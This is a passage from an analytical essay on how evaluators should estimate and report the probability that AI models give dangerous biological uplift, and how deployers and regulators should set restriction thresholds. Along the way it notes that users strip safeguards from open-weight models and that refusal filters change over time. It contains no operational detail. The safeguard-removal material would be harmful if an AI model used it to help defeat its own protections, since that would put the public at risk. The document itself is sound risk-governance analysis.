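| Result | Range | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 0.05 to 0.60 | Undecided | Undecided | Restrict |
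| Flagged | 0.19 to 0.87 | Undecided | Restrict | Restrict |
| Not flagged | 0.007 to 0.16 | Stay open | Undecided | Undecided |

The trial could help A or B, because a clean result would settle A's decision and a flag would settle B's. But a flag would also widen the range, and a clean result would make C, which had been sure, undecided. C could keep restricting in that case. Still, evaluators should not promise that more evidence will always narrow a range or make decisions easier.

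A and B also need a probability to tell what the trial is worth. If the true probability is 0.05, a flag would raise it only to 0.19 and A would stay open anyway, so the trial would be worth nothing to A. At 0.40, the trial would save A about 1.7 on average. Gathering more evidence therefore only postpones the choice of a rule, though this is sensible if the trial is cheap and the deployer can easily reverse its interim decision.

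Trials cannot help an evaluator who starts from complete ignorance. If the range of probabilities is 0 to 1, it will still be 0 to 1 after this trial, whatever the result, because evidence cannot change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Philosophers call this belief inertia. To learn from evidence, the evaluator has to rule out the extremes first, which requires some judgment about what is plausible.

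### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians, who represent all uncertainty with precise probabilities, think intervals are unnecessary. In their view, averaging the possible probabilities, as in the earlier case of two statistical models, already accounts for ignorance. The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote on climate policy, advises people who lack firm probabilities to "do your best with probabilities and values". Richard Jeffrey, who wanted scientists to report probabilities and leave decisions to others, was willing to spread his belief evenly over the possibilities and call this a precise description of his uncertainty.

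Bayesians also argue that intervals can lead to foolish choices. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone offers you two bets, one after the other, on a coin you know nothing about. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5. But if your probability of heads is the whole interval from 0 to 1, each bet has a worst-case expected loss of 10, so you might refuse both. Other philosophers replied that some rules for intervals forbid refusing both, and Elga accepted this in a correction. A deployer using the worst-case rule can avoid this mistake by applying the rule to a whole plan rather than to one decision at a time.

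In practice, it is also harder to hold evaluators accountable for intervals than for single probabilities. The Brier score rewards an evaluator for reporting the probability they believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mathematicians have proved that no single-number score can reward honest intervals in the same strict way. An evaluator can usually avoid being proved wrong by always reporting a wide interval, such as 0.05 to 0.60, but such a report is rarely useful.

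The best reply to the Bayesians is that choosing a precise probability can require an assumption the evidence doesn't support. Suppose all you know is that a novice with AI would need between one and ten weeks to finish a task. If you treat every length of time as equally likely, the chance that they finish within two weeks is 11%. If you treat every speed, in tasks per week, as equally likely, it is 56%. Both assumptions look neutral, and the evidence favours neither. Deployer A would stay open at 11% and restrict at 56%, so if it were given a single number, its decision would depend on an arbitrary choice between measuring time and measuring speed.

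A single number also leaves out how much new evidence would change the estimate, which even Bayesians need to know. They can distinguish the familiar coin from the unfamiliar one by how far a few more tosses would change their estimate. A deployer considering another trial needs the same information, because a trial is worth more when the estimate could easily change.

The Bayesians are right that a deployer must eventually choose, and that choosing by instinct is no better than choosing by a rough probability. But the evaluator does not have to choose for everyone. From a range, C can see that its decision is safe, and A can see that its decision rests on judgment. If the evaluator adds a best guess, A has a reasonable default and others have a number they can score later.

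### Raising a rating because confidence fell

A developer that becomes less sure of its evidence may raise its risk rating, as Anthropic did when it moved its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". Whether that is sound depends on the initial estimate. Suppose an evaluator comes to think there is a 10% chance that their analysis is worthless, and would assign a probability of 0.5 if it were.

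| Original probability | Revised probability |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0545 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 |

Modest doubt about an estimate can greatly raise a tiny probability, as in the earlier 1-in-10,000 example, so Deployer C could have published at 0.005 but should hold back at 0.0545. The likelihood itself has risen, so a developer that raises a "very low" rating for this reason is not confusing likelihood with confidence. But the same doubt would leave a middling estimate unchanged and slightly lower a high one, so this reasoning does not justify raising a rating every time confidence falls.

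A developer might be basing its rating on the worst case. That can be a reasonable policy for its own products, but it reflects a choice about how cautious to be, and another deployer may want to choose differently. If the rating combines the probability with the developer's caution, outsiders cannot separate them. Better tests could also lower the rating without changing the probability, and readers would think the model had become safer.

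Under the IPCC's guidance, authors report lower confidence when they trust a finding less, and they stop giving a likelihood if the evidence becomes too weak. A developer could similarly write "probability about 0.5%, low confidence". If doubt had raised the estimate, it could instead write "about 5%, up from 0.5% because we trust our tests less". Deployer C would hold back after reading the second statement, but a deployer able to run its own tests would know that those tests might lower the estimate again.

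## How does an attacker who can choose change the estimate?

The cost-loss rule comes from weather forecasting, and it works there because the weather does not react to anyone's decisions. A frost is equally likely whether or not the farmer covers the crop, so the farmer needs only one probability. But people who want to misuse an AI model can respond to a refusal by trying another service, waiting for a better model or giving up. The amount of misuse a deployer faces therefore depends partly on its own safeguards and those of other deployers, and perhaps on what evaluators publish.

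When an intelligent adversary can observe a decision, the decision-maker needs a separate probability for each action it might take, as *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) explains. A restriction is then worth its cost when

H(open) − H(restricted) > cost of restricting

where H is the expected harm under each choice. If the restriction stops the misuse altogether, the left side is p × L and the rule is the same as before. If some of the misuse moves elsewhere, the restriction prevents less harm than it seems to.

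### Misuse that moves from B to A

At a probability of 0.36, Deployer B restricts its public service to avoid a loss of 40, while Deployer A, with only 10 to lose, stays open to its vetted laboratories. Suppose that half of the misuse behind B's loss moves to A, perhaps because some of the misusers can borrow or steal a vetted account. A's loss from misuse rises by 20, from 10 to 30. A still loses 4 by restricting, so its threshold falls from 4/10 (0.40) to 4/30 (about 0.13). A should now restrict too, although the evaluator's estimate is still 0.36.

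| Choices | A's expected loss | B's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay open | 3.6 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| Only B restricts | 10.8 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Both restrict | 4.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

The last row assumes that nobody moves on to a third deployer. The share of one half is invented, and the real share would be hard to measure because a deployer can see users leave but not where they go. But A's decision does not depend much on the share. At 0.36, A should restrict if its loss is above about 11, which would happen if just 3% of B's misuse moved to A. The filter from the earlier example, which costs 1 and averts 60% of the loss, was A's best choice when its loss was 10. With a loss of 30, the filter leaves A with an expected total of 5.32, so full restriction is better.

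If A stays open, B's restriction reduces the total loss by only 20, because it averts a loss of 40 at B but adds 20 at A. Whether B should count the added loss at A depends on who bears the harm. If B does count it, B should not restrict alone when more than about 72% of the misuse would reappear elsewhere. This could easily happen if someone has already published the weights of a similar model.

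Deployers who react to each other can end up worse off than if neither had restricted. At a probability of 0.15, B would restrict based on its own figures, and A would then have to do the same. Together they would lose 8, compared with an expected 7.5 if both had stayed open.

Displacement is a problem for labels in particular, because once B restricts, a label with its cut-off at A's original threshold no longer suits A, even though the model and the evidence have not changed. An estimate reported as 0.36 would not need revision.

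### Uplift lasts longer than the number of attempts

The estimate of 0.36 still holds because it concerns what happens when someone attempts the task. In a trial, the evaluator recruits participants and asks them to try, so the result does not depend on how many people outside it want to. B's restriction changes how many people turn to A's model, but not how much the model helps each one. The probability of an attempt, by contrast, can change as soon as a deployer adds a filter or a newspaper reports that a model is dangerous.

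Forecasts of attempts are also hard to score. If an evaluator predicts heavy misuse of B's service and B restricts it in response, the misuse may never happen, which would make a useful forecast look wrong. Forecasts of trial results don't have this problem as long as the participants haven't seen the forecasts.

Uplift is only fairly stable, because it depends on who makes the attempt. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) illustrates this with invented records of two kinds of attack, here called X and Y.

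| Attackers | Successes with X | Successes with Y |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with Y as with X. X has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers usually chose it. A defender who sees only the bottom row will think X is about four times as likely to succeed as Y, and will strengthen the defences against X. If the new defences push attackers from X to Y, each group's success rate will roughly double.

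Randomised trials avoid this problem because the evaluator, not the participant, decides who uses the model. Records of real misuse are still prone to it, because a model that skilled people prefer will have a worse record than another that would have helped them more. An evaluator should also report uplift separately for each level of skill, because a restriction may deter novices but not experts.

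An attacker can also wait for a better model. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches some minimum. Someone waiting for a 20% chance will not appear in misuse statistics for models that offer 5%. If many people are waiting for the same chance, attempts could rise suddenly when a model offers it, so a record of few attempts with weaker models is poor evidence about stronger ones.

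Safeguards can also change after a trial. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of a test with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 46% of the hazardous prompts in one run and 74% in a later one, apparently because Google had added or tightened a filter outside the model. Another developer's model fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. An uplift estimate for a filtered service may therefore be out of date within weeks, while an estimate for the same model without safeguards should last longer.

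### The dispute over terrorism risk

American risk analysts argued at length about whether anyone should assign a probability to an attack. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security completed an assessment that ranked 28 biological agents by the risk of terrorists using them. It used an event tree, which breaks an attack into a sequence of steps and gives each step a probability. Experts supplied these probabilities, including those for terrorists' choices, such as which target to attack.

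A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the method in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). It objected to assigning probabilities to terrorists' decisions in advance, as one might for earthquakes. It wrote that the probability of an adversary choosing a particular action should be "an output of analysis, not an input", and that analysts should work out what terrorists would do from their goals and what they can see of American defences. The committee also reported mathematical errors, and advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

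*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), written by five of the committee's members, uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an illustration. It argues that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and the choice of weapon, multiplied them, and dismissed the risk. This is not a very good argument, because any single plot among thousands is unlikely in advance, and a complete event tree adds up all the small probabilities. The committee's stronger objection was that the probabilities stayed the same when the defences changed.

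The Department of Homeland Security defended its work in *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008), saying that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. The department also criticised the committee's alternative models, in which attackers choose whatever does the most damage. It argued that even the US government, after a decade of sophisticated modelling, could not always predict which choices would do the most damage, and that attackers act on their expectations, which may be wrong.

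Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, made the fullest case for keeping the probabilities. Bennett had managed the department's assessment. They calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and the consequences of success. They agree that the probability of an attack is the hardest of these to estimate and that attackers adapt. They propose estimating it for a stated baseline of current defences, and again whenever the defences change. They would show decision-makers both estimates, because defenders seldom know whether terrorists have noticed a new defence.

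This would work well for Deployer A. An evaluator could tell A to expect one level of misuse while B is open and three times as much after B restricts. The same approach would also improve Anthropic's published estimate for novel weapons, which gives each threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt. That chance presumably depends on which models the actor can use and how helpful they seem, so readers need to know what access and safeguards the range assumes.

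Brown and Cox replied that attackers may also learn things that defenders don't know. In their main example, an attack has a 60% chance of success at one port and a 30% chance at another. A successful attack on an undefended port would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 at one port, or to 200,000 at both. If the attacker knows only the two probabilities, they will choose the easier port, and the defender should concentrate on it.

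But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether the attack on the easier port would work, and will switch to the other port if it wouldn't. Defending only the easier port then saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Defending both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Splitting the defences is now better, although the defender has no new information.

People choosing between AI services can easily do this kind of research, since they can see which services refuse them. An evaluator who assumes that all attackers will use the most promising model will miss those who try it, fail and go elsewhere. Asking experts to allow for what attackers know does not solve the problem. Brown and Cox wrote in a later exchange that it may be "worse than useless" when attackers know things the experts do not.

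They advise preparing for several possible attacks instead of guessing where one will come, especially by building systems that recover quickly. For AI misuse, this favours protections that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as early detection of outbreaks. But their claim that experts predict the actions of foreign leaders and combatants slightly worse than random guessing is too strong. The best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project gave informative probabilities on such questions. Those forecasts probably had little influence on the governments they were about, whereas a report on AI misuse may reach the people it describes.

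### Working out what an attacker would do

Adversarial risk analysis tries to keep the probabilities while making the attacker's choice a result of the analysis. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, present it as an alternative to game theory, which usually assumes that each side knows what the other believes and can calculate perfectly. (Banks had served on the Research Council's committee.) Deployer A could use it as follows:

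1. Describe what attackers might want, know and be able to afford, with a probability for each possibility.
2. Pick one possible attacker at random and work out that person's best option, given A's safeguards.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The share of attackers who choose A's model is the probability that an attacker will choose it.
4. Do the same for every set of safeguards A is considering, and choose the set with the lowest expected loss.

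Suppose that B has restricted its service, and that its former misusers each value what they could do with A's model at 1. The effort each needs to get past A's vetting, measured on the same scale, is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. Half of the misusers will find it worthwhile, which could produce an estimate like "half of the misuse moves". If A tightens its vetting so that everyone needs 0.5 more effort, only a quarter will move. If the model is more helpful and they value it at 1.5, three quarters will move under the original vetting. Uplift can therefore increase the number of attempts as well as their chance of success.

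The order of events also matters. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) includes one version in which the defender sets up protections, the attacker observes them and decides whether to attack, and the defender then recovers from any damage. This suits a public chatbot, whose refusals anyone can see. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to threats from inside an organisation. It may be a better guide for Deployer A, because its misusers would include people who had passed its checks.

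The method still requires a lot of guesswork. Banks and colleagues call the probability of the opponent's action "the most difficult quantity to obtain" in practice. Analysts may be wrong about what attackers want or how they make decisions, since some may imitate earlier attacks or choose almost at random. But the guesses are easier to debate. A security specialist may have no opinion on whether 50% of misusers would move to A, but could have good grounds for judging how hard it is to obtain a vetted account. A large developer could reasonably do this work, while a small deployer would probably do better to check whether its decision changes when attempts double or triple.

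### When a ranking helps the attacker

Blackwell's result that more detail cannot hurt careful users may not hold if attackers also read the report. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) wrote against a common presumption that more knowledge is always better. He defined information hazards as risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of his categories, includes the "attention hazard", in which drawing attention to an idea increases the risk even if the idea is already known. A list of the most helpful models for a harmful task could create this hazard without containing any technical instructions.

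Suppose one of five similar services raises a novice's chance of success from 2% to 10%, while the other four make no difference. A novice who picks a service at random has a 3.6% chance of success. If an evaluator publishes a ranking, the chance rises to 10%. If the deployer of the most helpful service then restricts it, the chance falls to 2%, which is lower than before publication.

If attempts are spread evenly over a year and every attacker reads the ranking, publishing it reduces the number of successes only if the deployer restricts access within about ten weeks. Telling the deployer privately before publishing would be better still. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish argue in an essay on hazardous biological information that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefits of sharing an idea while avoiding most of the risk. With downloadable weights, however, nobody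 can restrict the copies already in circulation, and the ranking would remain useful to attackers until something better became available.

A ranking is also less useful to deployers than to attackers. An attacker choosing between models needs only their order, while a deployer applying the cost-loss rule needs the probability for its own model. The Research Council criticised the 2006 assessment for reporting only relative risks, because decision-makers need some idea of how large the risks actually are. Yet Ezell and colleagues point out that experts find relative judgements easier to make, so evaluators may be tempted to publish rankings, which help attackers most. Evaluators could avoid this by sending each deployer only the probability for its own model, since anyone can sort the probabilities if they are all public. Vague labels have an advantage here, since an attacker has no reason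 to prefer one of five models marked "High".

Publishing a ranking can also make it wrong. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, terrorists avoid the two attacks that the government ranks as most likely, expecting strong defences, and the two it ranks as least likely, expecting them to fail, so they choose the one in the middle. In another, they attempt whichever attack the government thinks is most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would come true.

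How much an attacker gains from a published comparison of AI models depends on what they could find out alone. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that easily rediscovered information is fairly safe to share if the only likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups. Sharing it is riskier when there are many unsophisticated groups, because some of them would never have worked it out. A skilled team can compare models for itself, so a ranking would mainly help novices. SecureBio publishes a dashboard that compares how often models from ten developers refuse hazardous prompts. That probably adds little risk, because anyone can discover a refusal by asking. A table showing which model best compensates for a novice's lack of laboratory skill would be more worrying, because finding that out takes an expensive trial.

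The evidence that publicity inspires attackers is mostly anecdotal. According to Lewis and colleagues, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a RAND working paper, reports that an al-Qaeda programme began after one of the group's leaders had studied Western biomedical publications. Both accounts may be true. The planned attack never took place. These cases justify caution, but they don't show how often a risk assessment changes an attacker's plans.

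### What secrecy costs

Keeping estimates secret leaves honest deployers to guess. B could easily keep access open when it should restrict it, while a skilled attacker may learn what the model can do by using it.

Secrecy can also make a mistaken estimate of danger harder to correct. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 report of a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins seemed unable to neutralise. The scientists withheld its genetic sequence to prevent misuse, a precaution that looked sensible but also limited who could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Uplift studies can contain similar mistakes. SecureBio and RAND could correct the eight-week laboratory trial only because they had access to the participants' notebooks and conversations.

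Critics of secrecy also argue that it drives worrying research underground and keeps well-meaning people from recognising a danger. Developers have another reason to favour secrecy, because a high estimate may delay a launch or embarrass them. Koessler and colleagues warn that limits on acceptable risk may encourage developers to produce artificially low estimates. A developer would not need to lower its estimates if it could withhold any high one as an information hazard.

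Publishing can also discourage attackers. In the example of the two ports, the risk is lowest when the attacker can research both targets thoroughly, because there is a 28% chance that they will learn that neither attack would work, and give up. Brown and Cox suggest that defenders could deter attacks by revealing credible information about their countermeasures. A developer could do the same by publishing evidence that its filters work, or that novices with its model usually fail. Such claims would deter people only if they were true, since people can check many of them themselves.

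Lewis and colleagues recommend releasing information in the way that most advantages good actors over bad ones, which often means something between full publication and silence. They also want researchers to consider the hazards before the work begins. A late attempt at secrecy can backfire, because a public argument over whether to suppress a result draws attention to its importance. RAND's working paper sets a schedule for this, with reviews before a project is approved, within eight weeks of its start and at the end. An evaluator who follows such a schedule has to set the rules for redaction before knowing whether the results will embarrass the developer.

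## Can deployers be left to set their own thresholds when others bear the harm?

The calculations so far counted every loss as the deployer's own. But if someone used a model to start an epidemic, most victims would have no connection to the company that deployed it. A deployer that considers only its own losses will set its threshold too high for everyone else.

Suppose Deployer B would bear a tenth of the loss of 40, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public would bear the rest. Restricting still costs B 4, so its private threshold is 4/4 = 1. B would not gain by restricting even if it were certain that the uplift was dangerous. Society's threshold is still 4/40 = 0.10. At a probability of 0.36, the expected loss from leaving the service open is 1.44 for B and 12.96 for everyone else.

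Better reporting does not solve this problem. An evaluator who reports 0.36 instead of "High" helps B apply its threshold accurately, but the threshold itself puts the public at risk.

### Many publishers, one mistake

Deployers who care about everyone equally can still do too much harm if each decides alone. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's net benefit. Some estimates are too high and some too low, but the most optimistic member goes ahead whatever the others think.

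In their model, the action has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good, and each person's estimate is V plus a random error. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, the chance that at least one of N people acts on a harmful idea is

1 − F(−V)^N

When the errors follow a bell curve and V is one standard deviation below zero, each person has a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

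Publishing weights fits the model closely, because several developers may have similar models around the same time and one release can make the others' restraint nearly pointless. The publisher also can't correct a mistake by recalling the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month, and that users have already modified thousands of downloadable text models to disable their safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may also be able to study downloadable models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Deployer C's release could therefore weaken the filters that A and B rely on.

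One remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for people to share their evidence before deciding. A published probability helps by replacing many separate estimates with one. But if that estimate is wrong, everyone will make the same mistake, and deployers who agree on the probability may still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Another remedy, for people who cannot communicate, is to require a safety margin. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each of four people should act only if their estimate of the action's value is at least one standard deviation above zero.

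A group can also agree to decide together. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could settle the safety questions, and they agreed on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar the following February. Obeying national law can have the same effect within a country. But the problem remains between countries, because a developer in the most permissive one can publish weights that anyone in the world can download.

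The main objection is that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply to the objection that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past scholars may have been too deferential for other reasons.

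There is historical evidence against giving everyone a veto. In the same model, too, if each of four bodies could block a release that was truly worthwhile by one standard deviation of their estimation error, at least one would wrongly block it about half the time. But releasing a dangerous model's weights resembles another of the paper's cases, in which an Australian landowner imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, reportedly saying that they "could do little harm".

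### Four ways to set the threshold

A government could give deployers full information and let them choose their own thresholds. It could make them pay for the harm they cause, set a minimum standard that they may exceed, or impose one threshold on all of them. The table compares these approaches for Deployers A, B and C, with losses of 10, 40 and 400. It assumes that each deployer bears a tenth of its loss unless a rule changes that, and that attackers do not move between services. The figures are total expected losses, including the public's.

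| Rule | At p = 0.36 | At p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Each deployer considers only its own losses | 22.0 | 9.0 |
| Each deployer pays for all the harm | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Everyone must restrict above 0.10 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| Everyone must restrict above 0.01 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Everyone must keep expected harm to 4 or less | 11.6 | 5.0 |

Making deployers fully liable for harm gives the best achievable result here, and the government does not need to know what a restriction would cost each deployer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares AI developers with chemical manufacturers, who can be liable for pollution even if they were not negligent. It also mentions the counter-argument that researchers are already trying to make AI safe enough.

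The larger difficulty is that courts could rarely make a deployer pay for all the harm it causes. Suppose B's loss of 40 is a 1% chance of a disaster costing 4,000, and B is worth only 1,000. B can pay at most 1,000, so its expected payment is 10 and its threshold is 0.40. It would stay open at 0.36 because it would pay for only a quarter of the expected harm. Deployer C might avoid paying because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, developers cannot trace how people use weights after release. If courts could link only one case in ten to C, its threshold would rise from 0.01 to 0.10.

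Insurance could help if insurers charged more for riskier models, because a deployer would then pay for the risk before any disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, but treats catastrophes as a separate problem. It favours liability regardless of fault, up to a limit, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. With a limit of 1,000, B's threshold would be 0.40, the same as with bankruptcy.

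A single probability threshold for everyone has the same weakness as a single label. For example, a threshold of 0.10 lets C publish at a probability of 0.02, with an expected loss of 8. Calling 0.10 a minimum does not help, because although C could hold back at 0.02, it has no financial reason to if it bears only a tenth of the harm.

A minimum standard works much better if it limits expected harm instead of the probability of uplift. A limit of 4 gives each deployer the same threshold as the cost-loss rule, and any deployer can still be stricter. This limit matches full liability exactly only because a restriction costs each deployer 4. But someone must estimate the harm as well as the probability, which is a weakness of this standard.

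### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose deriving capability thresholds from a limit on risk. A regulator or developer first states how large an increase in the chance of a given harm is acceptable. Analysts then model how an AI's abilities could lead to that harm, and look for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and it comes with safeguards that should bring the risk back below the limit.

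Righetti's scenario for lone attackers illustrates how an acceptable level of risk could be converted into a capability threshold. In that scenario, AI adds 10 percentage points of laboratory uplift and raises the yearly probability of an epidemic by 0.85 points. If the acceptable increase in that probability were 0.1 points and harm rose in proportion to uplift, the capability threshold would be about 1.2 percentage points of laboratory uplift. With safeguards that stopped 90% of misuse, the threshold would be about 12 points.

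No existing trial could detect an uplift of 1.2 points. With a baseline success rate of 5%, a trial would need almost 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Righetti's estimate is also so uncertain that the threshold derived from it could be far off.

Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform decisions without settling them, partly because there are few past incidents to learn from and the relevant knowledge is divided. Developers know what their models can do, while governments know more about malicious groups. If a risk estimate exceeds the limit, the developer could be required to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, instead of automatically stopping the release. Different assessors could each judge one step of an attack without estimating the total risk, which would make it harder for a developer to produce a conveniently low estimate.

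Other industries offer little guidance on where to set the limit. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Many regulators seem to have copied each other's figures. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Many industries require operators between two such limits to keep reducing the risk until the cost would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. This approach would suit uncertain uplift estimates better than a single limit, because an error near a limit would change how much a deployer had to do but would not always reverse the decision.

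Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to choose the limit. That seems right for harm to third parties, who have no say in a company's framework but can at least vote. The regulator doesn't have to estimate the uplift, which an evaluator can still do.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Anthropic previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It changed this policy in February 2026, partly because it no longer thought it could keep risk acceptable by itself. Anthropic now argues that total risk depends on every developer, and that if one paused to add protections while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other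 developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

The argument relies on a distinction between absolute risk, which is the total danger from a developer's models, and marginal risk, which is the danger those models add to what other developers' models already create. Marginal risk is the right quantity for one company deciding alone, as the earlier example of misuse moving from B to A showed, but it can lead a group of companies to very bad decisions.

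Suppose five developers offer equally helpful models, each with a 0.36 probability of the same dangerous uplift. Misuse would cause a loss of 200 if the uplift were real, and each developer would lose 4 by restricting its model. Because a misuser refused by one developer can go to another, each developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of almost zero, and none restricts its model. The expected loss from misuse is then 72, which the developers could have prevented by all restricting their models, at a combined loss of 20.

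Koessler and colleagues warn of this outcome, particularly if developers also count models that they expect competitors to release. Each developer may then act recklessly because it predicts that the others will. A developer that wants to publish its model's weights can also nearly always find a reason to think that someone else will soon do the same.

Anthropic's policy partly guards against abuse of the argument. The company promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its marginal contribution is small. If it relies on marginal risk to justify proceeding while the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. When the argument plays a major role in a decision, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve it. Anthropic also says it will delay development as needed if it has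 a clear lead with a model that could automate or dramatically speed up research, because in that situation it is false that "someone else will do it".

GovAI's analysts accept that the collective action problem is real, but think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its implied commitment to pause. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because it would have been costly to the company. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release will not get the same reaction. The analysts fear other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and they argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should press harder for regulation.

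That last point is the strongest, because a rule binding on all five developers in the example would remove the reason for ignoring absolute risk. Until such a rule exists, an evaluator should report both marginal and absolute risk, since a cloud host deciding alone needs the marginal figure and a regulator deciding for everyone needs the absolute one.

### Triggers for biological tools

Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) at RAND apply the idea of common thresholds to specialised biological software in *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. They observe that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to particular advances in these tools. Their "if-then" framework links specific hazardous capabilities to responses, including preparations that policymakers can make before a tool reaches the threshold. *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence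 futures* reports that participants in RAND workshops strongly supported concrete triggers of this kind. Panjabi (2026) also strongly supports them in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, and argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough.

Deciding early matters most for downloadable models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, warns that without evaluation in advance, people may discover only after someone has misused a model that it had crossed a dangerous threshold.

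An if-then rule needs a stated probability, just as developers' own capability thresholds do. For example, a rule could be "if there is more than a 10% chance that a tool can do X, limit access to vetted users". The probability could be lower for a tool that its publisher cannot withdraw.

### What restrictions cost researchers

The tools that worry biosecurity specialists are often the ones that scientists most want. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) notes that an earlier RAND report recommended protecting tools and datasets that also contribute to medical advances. Restricting weights can also harm safety by keeping independent researchers from studying systems close to the leading ones, as the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let them do.

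Deployers can ignore these costs just as they can ignore harm to the public. Suppose B's cost of 4 covers only its own lost sales, and the researchers it turns away lose another 6. The full cost of restricting is then 10, so society's threshold is 10/40 = 0.25. If the law made B pay for all misuse but gave it no credit for the benefits to researchers, B would restrict above 4/40 = 0.10, well below society's threshold. Liability alone can therefore overcorrect, making a deployer that was too lax restrict too soon.

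Exemptions for vetted researchers can recover much of the loss. If they saved 5 of the 6 units but let through 5% of the misuse, society would lose 5 units from B's restriction and avoid 38 units of harm, so the threshold would be about 0.13. At a probability of 0.20, the expected total loss is 5.4 for restricting with exemptions, 8 for staying open, and 10 for restricting everyone. These numbers are invented, and the benefits of research are especially hard to value. Koessler and colleagues point out that shipping regulators have used company revenue to measure an industry's benefits, but revenue would miss many scientific advances.

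### Who decides under current rules

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can sign a code of practice that sets out how to manage severe risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, signatories commit to specifying their own criteria for acceptable risk, judging their models against those criteria and deciding whether to proceed. CSET calls the code's safety chapter a minimum standard that goes well beyond current industry practice. But the minimum applies to the process, so two developers could both meet it with very different limits on risk.

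California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also lets developers set their own thresholds. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than a bill the governor had vetoed the year before.

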